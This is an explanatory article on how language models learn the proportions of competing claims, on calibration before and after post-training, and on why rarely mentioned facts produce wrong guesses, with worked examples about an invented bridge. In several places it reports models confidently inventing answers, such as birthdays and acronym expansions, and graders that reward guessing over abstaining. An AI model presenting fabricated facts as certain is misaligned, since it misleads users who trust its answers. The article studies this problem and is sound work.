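# How language models might represent uncertainty through the distribution of claims in their training data

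## Agreed, disputed and rarely mentioned facts

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, the training corpus, which includes web pages, books, articles and computer code. Some facts appear in the corpus far more often than others. The capital of France appears in a huge number of documents, and they agree about it. Mother Teresa's birth date appears in many, and some of them differ by a day. The birthday of an ordinary person may appear in a single obituary, or nowhere. Someone who had read the whole corpus would speak about these three facts with different degrees of confidence. Researchers want to know whether a language model learns the same differences during training, how it represents them, and whether its answers can reflect them. If they can, a chatbot could hedge, give both versions of a disputed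 date, or say that it doesn't know instead of inventing an answer.

### How developers make a chatbot

Training begins with next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one. Given a stretch of text from the corpus, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that the token that really followed gets a little more probability. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these steps,

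$$p(w_1 \dots w_n) = \prod_i p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1}),$$

so the model also gives, in effect, one probability to "the bridge opened in 1912" and another to "the bridge opened in 1913". Nothing in the procedure marks either sentence as true or false, a point that OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses: the model receives examples of fluent language and no labels.

A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text the way similar text usually continues. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce another question, because quizzes list questions one after another.

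Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Almost everyone who uses a chatbot is using a post-trained model.

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. The word sometimes also covers answers that contradict a document or an instruction in the user's prompt. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes these answers from errors about the world, which are the ones that matter for the bridge.

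Models differ widely in how often they abstain, meaning that they decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong. The two models answered nearly the same share correctly, 22% and 24%.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when a calibrated model gives option A on multiple-choice questions a probability of 30%, A is correct about 30% of the time (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024, *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*). Base models often come close to this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning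 and less so after it. A calibrated model can still lack knowledge. A model that gave every day of the year an equal chance of being a stranger's birthday would be perfectly calibrated but no help in guessing the date.

### One bridge, four corpora

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot what year a town's bridge opened. The bridge is invented, so we can specify exactly what the training corpus contains. Here are four versions of that corpus, each with the answer a careful person would want.

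| Case | Documents that give 1912 | Documents that give 1913 | Answer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0 | "1912", plainly |
| B | 700 | 300 | Both years, and that 1912 is the more common |
| C | 1 | 0 | "Possibly 1912", with a warning that the basis is thin |
| D | 0 | 0 | "I don't know" |

The right-hand column is a judgement about what makes a good answer, and it is consistent with norms that developers have published. In its guidance for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. In case A, a chatbot that added caveats to a date on which a thousand sources agree would fail by conveying too little confidence. Anthropic's list of faults also includes the "wishy-washy response" given when caution doesn't require it.

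In case B, answering "1912" alone hides the dispute, while "1912 or 1913, sources differ" wrongly suggests an even split. In case D, the assistant can add related information to "I don't know", such as that the railway over the bridge dates from 1910, if the corpus mentions it. Kalai and colleagues similarly observe that bluffs tend to be too precise, such as "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would have been honest.

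All four cases have counterparts in real corpora. Country capitals resemble case A, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models rarely get capitals wrong. Obituaries contain many examples of case C, since many birth and death dates appear in print only once. Disputes like case B are also common. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites a finding by Yuan and colleagues that 57.2% of real questions return web paragraphs that contradict one another.

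Some of those contradictions would turn out not to be real. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), a study of chatbots that search the web, gives the example of a query about when Toyota first came. The search snippets offer 1933, 1937 and 1955 but leave out the context a reader would need to tell what each date refers to. Similarly, perhaps the first carts crossed the bridge in 1912 and the mayor cut the ribbon in 1913, in which case the best answer explains both dates and there is no dispute to report. This example assumes that the 700 and the 300 documents really do disagree about the same event.

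Sources disagree slightly about Mother Teresa's birth date. The film database IMDb gives 26 August 1910, and the website Poem of Quotes gives the 27th. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 questions with two or more conflicting answers, each backed by an authoritative public source, and put them to 32 models without any documents to consult. The best model, Kimi-K3, gave every documented answer on 52.4% of the questions. On another 45.3% it gave a documented answer but left out another, and on the remaining 2.4% it recalled nothing correct or added something false. So the leading models nearly always give a documented answer but often omit the dispute. The test scores only what a model writes, so a model that omits the 27th may still have that date stored in its parameters.

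### Two ways to be unsure

The cases in the table differ in two quantities, fact frequency and claim distribution. Fact frequency is the number of times the corpus states a fact. The corpus states "1912" 1,000 times in case A, 700 times in case B and once in case C. The claim distribution is the share of the texts on a question that give each competing answer. All the texts give 1912 in cases A and C, while in case B 70% give 1912 and 30% give another year. Cases A and C have the same shares, and cases A and B have the same number of documents that discuss the opening year, so a model needs some trace of both quantities to give all four answers in the table.

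*PhantomBench* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as showing that the rarer a concept is in the pretraining data, the more likely a model is to fabricate something about it. A model can't work out an arbitrary date, because it follows no pattern. Frequently mentioned facts can still be disputed. In case B, the corpus repeats each of the two years hundreds of times, and a model could store both very firmly.

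Two kinds of uncertainty follow from this. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data or a better model would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty, in this setting, comes from disagreement in the data, and it remains even if a model has learned exactly what its texts contain. Case D is purely epistemic because one reliable document would resolve it. In case B, a model with a perfect record of the corpus would still have a 700 to 300 split, and adding a second copy of the corpus would only change the counts to 1,400 and 600. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also lists both conflicting information in the training data and gaps in a model's knowledge as sources of its uncertainty.

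The uncertainty about when the bridge opened remains only for a reader limited to the corpus. The bridge opened on a particular day, and the town archive might settle which one.

A disputed fact and a rarely mentioned one can produce the same probabilities. Suppose that a model gives 1912 a probability of 70% and 1913 a probability of 30%. It may have learned case B accurately, or it may have learned case C badly, with an imprecise memory of one document that leaves some probability on the neighbouring year. A chatbot should tell the user about the dispute in case B and about the weak memory in case C, but it cannot determine which case applies from these two numbers alone (methods for separating the two need further evidence from the model). Ahdritz and colleagues add the complication that a probability also depends on how many other words would fit. If a model writes "Sweden has beautiful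 lakes" after giving "lakes" a probability of 5%, the low figure does not indicate doubt about the lakes, because "landscapes" and "cities" would have fitted too. A low probability on "Finland" in a sentence that places the lake Vänern there is a real warning, since Vänern is in Sweden. For the bridge, "in 1912" and "two years before the war" compete for probability even though they make the same claim.

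### What the texts contain, what the model has stored, what is true

Arguments about chatbots often confuse three separate questions about the bridge. The first is what the texts contain, which can be answered by counting documents. The second is what the model has stored, which requires experiments on the model. The third is when the bridge opened, which requires evidence from outside both the texts and the model.

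Suppose all 1,000 documents in case A derive from one guidebook that misprints the year as 1912, when the true year is 1913. A model that answers "1912" has reproduced its corpus accurately but is wrong. No internal signal of doubt would help, because nothing in the corpus gives grounds for doubt. Now suppose the guidebook is right but the model answers "1921" because it failed to retain the correct year. The two mistakes look alike to a user, but the first calls for better sources and the second for better storage or more abstention. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that an incorrect answer need not come from random guessing, and cites TruthfulQA, a test on which models repeat common human misconceptions.

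What a model learned from its training texts can also become outdated. *Don't Pick a Winner* describes question-answering systems that combine a model with a database of facts, and finds that for facts that change, these systems sometimes use the model's outdated memory instead of the current database entry. That memory may have matched the training texts and been correct when developers gathered them.

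A model that gives 1912 a probability of 70% in case B matches its corpus, but it is calibrated only if the majority date is right in 70% of such disputes. That depends on how errors spread from one document to another. Three hundred documents that copy each other provide only as much evidence as one source.

### Three wrong birthdays

Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, is the first author of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 he and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large openly available model, for his birthday, and told it to reply with a day and month if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

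The prompt allowed the model not to answer, but it gave a date each time. Each date was in the format of a correct answer, so a user who asked only once would have had no reason to doubt it. Three attempts produced three different dates, which suggests that the model had not reliably memorized any of them. Kalai and colleagues do not count how often the birthday appears in DeepSeek's training data, so the example could belong to case C or case D, but a careful person would not have given a date in either case.

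Three attempts at one question are only an illustration, but the pattern appeared again in November 2025, when the same researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", all of which were wrong. To measure the pattern, Kalai and colleagues ran the 4,326 SimpleQA questions on four leading models of 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), with the scoring rule stated in each question. Under a rule equivalent to one point for a right answer and minus three for a wrong one, all four scored below the zero that a program would get by always answering "I don't know".

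### From the corpus to the answer

For a chatbot to treat the four bridges differently, without looking anything up, a chain of steps has to hold.

1. Training has to leave a trace of the corpus statistic in the model. If the 300 dissenting documents of case B leave no mark, nothing later in the chain can bring 1913 back.
2. The trace has to stay distinct from other things that move the model's probabilities. The bridge may have a famous architect, for instance, whose name makes the whole question look well covered although no document gives the year. Alternative wordings can produce spread where the sources agree.
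3. The trace has to be available while the model is composing its answer to this question in this wording. Information that a researcher can extract from a model's parameters with special tools may play no part in an ordinary reply.
4. The model has to act on it, by hedging, naming both years or abstaining.

Calibration is a property of a model's internal probabilities and does not by itself ensure that its answers show uncertainty, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) observes. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested whether they do in base models of Classical Chinese, English and Japanese, by counting phrases such as "perhaps" and "not sure". None of the models used such phrases significantly more often for questions outside its training data than for questions within it. How often the phrases appeared depended on the style of the training texts. The models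 were small and had no post-training, the stage at which developers can teach an assistant when to say "I don't know".

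## How training on text teaches a model the proportions of competing claims

Next-token prediction favours frequency matching, which means giving each competing claim a probability equal to its share of the training texts. The penalty that training minimizes is lowest at these probabilities. In case B, where 700 documents give 1912 and 300 give 1913, the ideal output is therefore 70% for 1912 and 30% for 1913.

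### Cross-entropy loss

The penalty is the cross-entropy loss. If the model gave probability $q$ to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is $-\ln q$. A token with probability 1 costs nothing, one with probability 0.5 costs 0.693, and one with probability 0.01 costs about 4.6. The unit is the nat, which goes with the natural logarithm. Because the probability of a sentence is a product over its tokens, and the logarithm turns a product into a sum, the loss on a whole statement is also minus the logarithm of its probability. The average over the corpus is

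$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\ln \hat p(x)\right],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the training texts and $\hat p$ is the model's.

Suppose that each of the 1,000 documents in case B contains the words "the bridge opened in" followed by a year, that each year is one token, and that the model divides all its probability between the two years. If it gives 1912 a probability of $q$, its average loss on the year is

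$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q).$$

| Probability of 1912 | Loss on a "1912" document | Loss on a "1913" document | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.389 |
| 1 | 0 | unbounded | unbounded |

Moving from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the loss by about 0.25 nats on each of the 700 majority documents but raises it by about 1.10 nats on each of the 300 others, so the total loss rises. A model that gave the majority date all the probability would incur an infinite loss on any document that gave a different date. The slope of the loss curve, $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q = 0.7$.

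A language model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. With cross-entropy loss, each of the 700 documents that give 1912 raises the score for 1912 in proportion to $1-q$, where $q$ is the model's probability for 1912, and each of the 300 documents that give 1913 lowers it in proportion to $q$. At $q = 0.9$, the increases add up to $700 \times 0.1 = 70$ and the decreases to $300 \times 0.9 = 270$, so training lowers the score. At $q = 0.7$, both add up to 210 and the score doesn't change.

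For any number of competing claims, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \hat p).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is the part of the loss that comes from disagreement in the data. It depends only on the texts, so training cannot reduce it. In case B it is 0.611 nats. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the shares in the texts. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise.

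### Proportions survive, counts do not

If the corpus instead had seven documents for 1912 and three for 1913, the upward and downward pushes at $q = 0.7$ would both be 2.1 instead of 210, and they would still balance. The ideal output is therefore the same as for 700 against 300. In cases A and C, the ideal probability of 1912 is likewise 1, whether a thousand documents give that date or only one does. If a model reached the ideal on every sentence, its probabilities would match the distribution of claims but would not show how often a fact appeared. The model would have to represent that count in some other way.

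Actual training falls short of the ideal, and it falls further short when fewer documents state a claim. Each document adjusts the model's parameters only slightly, and the same parameters are also used for every other subject in the corpus. After a single mention, the probability of 1912 may still be far below 1. A low probability can therefore result from incomplete learning of a rare claim, which can resemble disagreement between documents.

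Caution about new text has a similar effect. Laplace's rule of succession, a classical method for forecasting from few observations, adds one imaginary observation to each side before calculating each side's share. If 1912 and 1913 are the only possible years, the rule gives 1912 a probability of 0.999 after a thousand documents that all support it and 0.67 after just one. But it also gives 0.67 after seven documents for 1912 and three for 1913, so a reader who saw only the forecast could not tell how many documents there were or whether they disagreed.

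### Why calibration follows

Large models only approximate frequency matching, but calibration, a weaker property, requires much less. Kalai and colleagues give a short argument for this that uses a single adjustment to the model.

Take all the statements to which the model gives more than some fixed probability, and call this set $A$. The model's own output falls in $A$ with probability $\hat p(A)$, and the training texts fall in it with probability $p(A)$. The miscalibration is the difference,

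$$\delta = \left|\hat p(A) - p(A)\right|.$$

Statements that an overconfident model rates highly appear more often in its output than in its training data. An auditor could estimate $\delta$ without knowing which statements are true, by drawing a sample from each and comparing the share of statements that the model rates above the threshold.

Now multiply the probability of every statement in $A$ by a factor $s$, and rescale everything so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The loss becomes

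$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}(1) - p(A)\ln s + \ln\left(s\,\hat p(A) + 1 - \hat p(A)\right).$$

At $s = 1$, where the model is unchanged, the slope of this expression is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$, and its absolute value is $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, changing the factor slightly in one direction lowers the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. Any model flexible enough to approximate this one adjustment should therefore end training with a small $\delta$.

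In case B, a model that gives 1912 a probability of 0.9 has $\delta = 0.9 - 0.7 = 0.2$ for any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9. Setting $s$ to about 0.26 lowers the probability to 0.7 and makes the slope zero. The calculation is the same even if the bridge opened in 1913, because training compares the model only with its texts, not with the town archive.

A small $\delta$ meets only a weak standard of calibration. Kalai and colleagues compare it to taking only the days when a weather forecaster's chance of rain exceeds one fixed figure, and checking whether the average forecast matches the share of those days on which it rained. Under a stricter standard that the statistician Dawid proposed in 1982, it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other figure. Overconfidence about one bridge can also cancel underconfidence about another when $\delta$ is calculated.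 Kalai and colleagues need only the weaker standard for their lower bound on how often base models state falsehoods.

### Confidence in a meaning

Both arguments so far treat every statement as if it had one wording. But a base model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and the probability of any one of these wordings doesn't measure the model's confidence that the answer is Paris. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, explains why a model can still be calibrated on the meaning of its answers.

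They begin with a function $B$ that assigns every answer to a group of answers with the same meaning. The probability of a group $k$, given a question $x$, is the sum over its wordings $z$:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} \hat p(z \mid x).$$

A model's semantic confidence is the probability of its most common answer, counting answers with the same meaning as one. A researcher estimates it by sampling many answers to the same question, grouping them by meaning and taking the largest group's share. If 35 of 50 answers give 1912, semantic confidence is 70%. If the model is semantically calibrated, its most common answer is right for 70% of the questions with 70% semantic confidence.

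Suppose instead that answers given with 70% confidence are right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording in the top group by about 0.64 and then rescaling would bring the group down to 60% and reduce the average loss on these questions by about 0.023 nats. This reduction is small, but it is available on every such question, and cross-entropy training tends to find reductions like it.

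Nakkiran and colleagues call a model locally loss-optimal for a family of adjustments if none of them lowers its loss. Their family contains every rule that raises or lowers the top group by a factor set separately for each level of confidence. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated at every level of semantic confidence exactly when it is locally loss-optimal for this family. The theorem extends the reasoning behind $\delta$, which used a single factor above one threshold.

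It remains to show that training can actually make these adjustments. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make a "1912" answer less likely it has to alter its probabilities from the first token onwards. The altered probability of a token is proportional to

$$\text{old probability} \times \left[1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g\right],$$

where $e^{\tau}$ is the factor for the top group (0.64 in the example) and $g$ is the chance that an answer continuing with this token ends up in that group. The token "1912" has $g = 1$, so its weight falls by the full factor. "1913" has $g = 0$ and keeps its weight. An opening such as "The" leaves the year undecided, with $g$ around 0.7, and its weight falls to about 0.75 of what it was.

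To make the adjustment, the model has to estimate which group its answer will fall into before it starts writing. Under the theory, a base model should therefore be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers are distributed over the groups, even if it can't identify the correct answer.

Some steps in this argument are better supported than others. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that calibration and local loss optimality are equivalent. They also prove that a small computation can make the adjustments once the values of $g$ are available. This shows that a model could represent the adjustments, but not whether training finds them. The claim that pretraining exhausts all the easy improvements is an assumption, which earlier theory partly supports.

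### The measurements

To test the theory, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SimpleQA (hard factual questions), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics). The models had to answer in a short phrase, in a full sentence or, on the mathematics datasets only, with a chain of thought, writing out their reasoning before the answer. Each prompt began with five solved examples in the required style. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered, and grouped them using either a simple program or another language model.

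Nearly all the base models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Calibration did not improve as accuracy rose. A weaker model is right less often, but its answers are also more scattered on questions it would get wrong. The figures below are calibration errors for three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series on the competition problems. The measure, SmoothECE, is roughly the average distance between confidence and accuracy, so 0.03 corresponds to about three percentage points.

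| Qwen3 model | Short phrase | Full sentence | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, base | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 |
| 4 billion parameters, post-trained | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| 8 billion parameters, base | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| 8 billion parameters, post-trained | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| 14 billion parameters, base | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 |
| 14 billion parameters, post-trained | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

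An error of 0.951 means the post-trained model gave nearly the same answer every time and was nearly always wrong. Part of that gap may come from the difficulty of forcing a chatbot to answer a competition problem in one phrase. The full-sentence column is probably the fairer comparison, and the 14-billion-parameter model's error rises there too, from 0.024 to 0.504.

Chain of thought damages the calibration of base models, as the theory predicts. A model that has not yet worked through a problem usually can't predict its final answer, so it can't make the adjustment that would keep it calibrated. Unexpectedly, the base models were underconfident on the school problems, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the 50 samples. Post-trained models with a chain of thought were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the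 competition ones. The experiment didn't try chain of thought on trivia, so it gives no direct evidence about a model that reasons before it names the year of a bridge.

The post-trained models in the table have smaller calibration errors with chain of thought, but this doesn't establish that reasoning repairs their calibration. A model that always gives the same answer to a given question has a calibration error equal to its error rate, so if reasoning makes it right more often, its calibration error falls too. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows in theory and by experiment that differences in accuracy distort such comparisons between models.

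A further experiment tested whether models are better calibrated when they can predict their own answers. For five Qwen2.5 base models and all three answer styles, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's final answers directly from a school arithmetic problem. The base model was well calibrated where the add-on learned this easily. The add-on learned poorly in the chain-of-thought cases and for the smallest model answering in sentences, and calibration errors were also high in these cases. The test covered only fifteen combinations of model and answer style on one dataset, but the theory had predicted the pattern.

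Image classifiers also train with cross-entropy loss, and some of them are badly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference from language models to when training stops. Developers of language models watch the loss on text outside the training set and stop before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training while the loss gets worse.

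### How post-training changes the proportions

OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4 became less calibrated on multiple-choice questions after reinforcement learning, and some more recent models have also lost calibration after further training. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are trained to follow requests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, calibration error rose from 4.4% to 21.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 1.2% to 22.3% for Mistral-7B and from 0.5% to 5.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy barely changed for Qwen (71.8% to 71.7%) or Mistral (59.6% to 59.7%), so the distortion Yang and colleagues warn of can't explain those two results. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, calibration error rose much less, by between 0.5 and 4.4 percentage points.

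Reinforcement learning removes the incentive to match the texts. Suppose a grader gives one point for the right date and nothing for a wrong one, and suppose that in disputes like case B the majority date is right 70% of the time. A model that writes 1912 with probability $q$ earns on average

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.$$

This is a straight line with its highest point at $q = 1$. The grader gives an average score of 0.58 for keeping the 70:30 split and 0.70 for always writing 1912. Cross-entropy loss, by contrast, grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1.

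Developers usually restrain this drift. As *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains, training starts from the base model and penalizes departures from it, so that reinforcement learning mostly redistributes probability among answers the base model could already give. If $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty and $r$ the reward, the best model under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to

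$$\hat p(\text{answer}) \times e^{r/\beta}.$$

If the reward is 1 for answering 1912 and 0 for answering 1913, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the share of answers giving 1912 rises from 70% to about 95%. With $\beta = 0.1$, only about one answer in 50,000 would be 1913. 1913 keeps some probability, but a user who asks once will almost never see it.

Researchers disagree about how much of the damage to calibration comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the earlier supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers with the cross-entropy loss. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. But *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their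 Own Responses* (2026) cites Zhu and colleagues (2023), who identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes. In their preprint, Nakkiran and colleagues singled out reinforcement learning, but in their ICLR 2026 abstract they attribute the damage to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general.

The two findings are compatible because supervised fine-tuning still teaches a model to match the proportions of claims, but in the example answers. If every example answers a question about a date with one confident year, a model minimizes its loss by doing the same, whatever the wider corpus contains. The chat format may also affect confidence. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer that the conversation presents as their own than in the same answer from a user.

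A post-trained model can retain useful information about its reliability that the base model learned, even when its own output probabilities have become unreliable. *BaseCal* (2026) converts the post-trained model's last-layer activations into the form the base model would have produced, then uses the base model's output layer to calculate a confidence. Across five datasets and three model families, this reduced calibration error by an average of 42.90% compared with the best earlier methods that also need no labelled answers.

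### Averages, minority claims and prompts

Calibration is a property of a set of questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 70% confidence each. It gets all 50 right in one half of the set but only 20 of 50 in the other, where a popular error dominates the texts. With 70 correct answers, it is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, even though its confidence is too low for the first half and too high for the second. Nakkiran and colleagues note that TruthfulQA, a test built on common misconceptions, does not meet their theory's requirement that the questions be typical of the training texts, so poor calibration there would be consistent with the theory.

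Their result also covers only the most common answer. Semantic calibration constrains the 70% on 1912, but it doesn't require the other 30% to go to 1913, so a model that spread it over ten invented years could pass the same test. Nakkiran and colleagues think calibration of the full distribution is too much to expect, because it would require a family of adjustments too large to learn. This is a serious gap for a chatbot that should report both dates, because it has to get the minority claim right. They also didn't count how often the training texts state each answer. Direct evidence about the proportions comes from experiments that train models on corpora with known contradictions.

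Finally, the proportions that a model learns depend on the preceding words. Suppose the thousand documents in case B consist of 500 guidebooks, of which 450 give 1912, and 500 newspaper articles, of which 250 do. The total is still 700 to 300, but a model now achieves the lowest loss by giving 1912 a probability of 90% after the opening of a guidebook and 50% after the opening of a newspaper article. A user's question resembles neither opening, and the probability the model gives 1912 in its answer depends on what kind of text it treats the question as part of. Nakkiran and colleagues included five solved examples in each prompt, which helped establish the kind of text in advance, and they note that their theory requires prompts reasonably close to the training texts.

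Rewording a question within one style seems to matter less, at least before post-training. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 on paraphrases of the same questions. The base model was already well calibrated on each single wording, and sampling across several paraphrases did little to improve its calibration. The chat model's answers varied more between paraphrases, so its confidence on one wording is a less reliable guide to how it would answer another.

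## Why rarely mentioned facts lead to wrong guesses

Real models do much better on facts like case A than on facts like case C, even though the ideal output is the same for both. One reason is that they learn poorly from a few mentions. Another is that a corpus in which many facts appear only once probably lacks many others, and training a base model on next-token prediction favors guessing at those.

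### Accuracy rises with the number of mentions

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' accuracy with how often facts appear in text. They estimated a fact's frequency by using name-recognition software to count the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of those with ten thousand.

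The count is rough. When the researchers read a sample of 300 matching documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Counting pairs still predicted accuracy better than counting single names. Among questions with fewer than five matching documents, the number of documents that mentioned only Dante, or only Florence, no longer predicted accuracy. This suggests that a thousand articles about a bridge's famous architect would do little to help a model learn the year the bridge opened.

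Kandpal and colleagues found that people with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them were most accurate on the questions with the fewest matching documents, so those questions don't seem to be harder in themselves. They also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web pages, and chose 100 trivia questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on). Then they deleted every document that matched one of those questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents. Both models did badly on questions that had lost only a few, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a single document contributes. The second model also had 30% fewer training steps, which made it slightly worse in general.

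Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a measure of frequency that is easier to compute, the monthly page views of a subject's Wikipedia article. They tested ten models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions they wrote. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters got 15% and 16% right, and the strongest version of GPT-3 in the test got 19%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models mainly remember more about popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts does improve steadily with size, but so slowly that BLOOM would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match a person who has the text at hand. The two groups disagree about how much size helps with rare facts, but neither expected practical increases in size to solve the problem.

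Both studies used models that are now old. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 more recent models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and checked the title, authors, year and other details against catalogues. For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the curve

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma),$$

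where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other letters are fitted constants. Size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality. On the steep part of the curve, ten times as many parameters raised quality by about 0.22 within the Llama family, while ten times as many works on a topic raised it by about 0.08.

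Smith and colleagues suggest that a model stores more facts than it has separate directions for, so the facts interfere with one another. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger model has less interference. Their data fit this account but could also fit other explanations. They also had no access to the training corpora. In addition, a topic with more publications has more facts to learn as well as more repetitions of each.

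Two other studies from 2026 used models whose training data anyone can search. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026, *NanoKnow*) studied nanochat, a family of small models trained on 97 million educational web pages. They searched those pages for the answers to two standard sets of questions and used another language model to discard accidental matches. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 supporting pages as on questions with one to five, except in the smallest models, which could answer almost nothing. A model with 1.9 billion parameters gave the exact answer to 19.6% and 11.4% of the questions with supporting pages in the two sets. It did so for only 0.8% and 1.5% of the questions for which the search found no supporting page, which is roughly what case D looks like in practice.

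*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring case C. It tests OLMo 2, a family of post-trained models with a public corpus, on four-option questions, and compares questions about very frequent names with questions about names that occur exactly once. "Consistency" in the table below is the average share of repeated attempts in which the model chose its most common answer.

| OLMo 2 model | Frequent names, accuracy | Frequent names, consistency | Names seen once, accuracy | Names seen once, consistency |
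|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 86.5% | 92.7% | 53.6% | 74.0% |
| 13 billion parameters | 87.7% | 94.4% | 60.9% | 76.0% |
| 32 billion parameters | 92.2% | 97.0% | 68.2% | 82.5% |

Random guessing gets 25% of such questions right. If the smallest model had learned some answers and guessed the rest at random, a score of 53.6% would mean it had learned about 38% of them, compared with 82% for frequent names. These figures are probably too high, because a model can sometimes rule out wrong options without having learned the right one. Ye and colleagues also counted names by exact spelling, so a person whose full name appears once in the corpus may appear elsewhere under another form of the name.

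In the consistency columns, answers about names seen once vary more between attempts than answers about frequent names, so the spread of a model's answers partly reflects how rare a fact is. But the extra variation is too small to match the drop in accuracy. For the smallest model, consistency exceeds accuracy by about 20 percentage points on names seen once and by only 6 on frequent names. A user who took agreement between attempts as a measure of confidence would therefore overestimate the model's accuracy most on names seen once.

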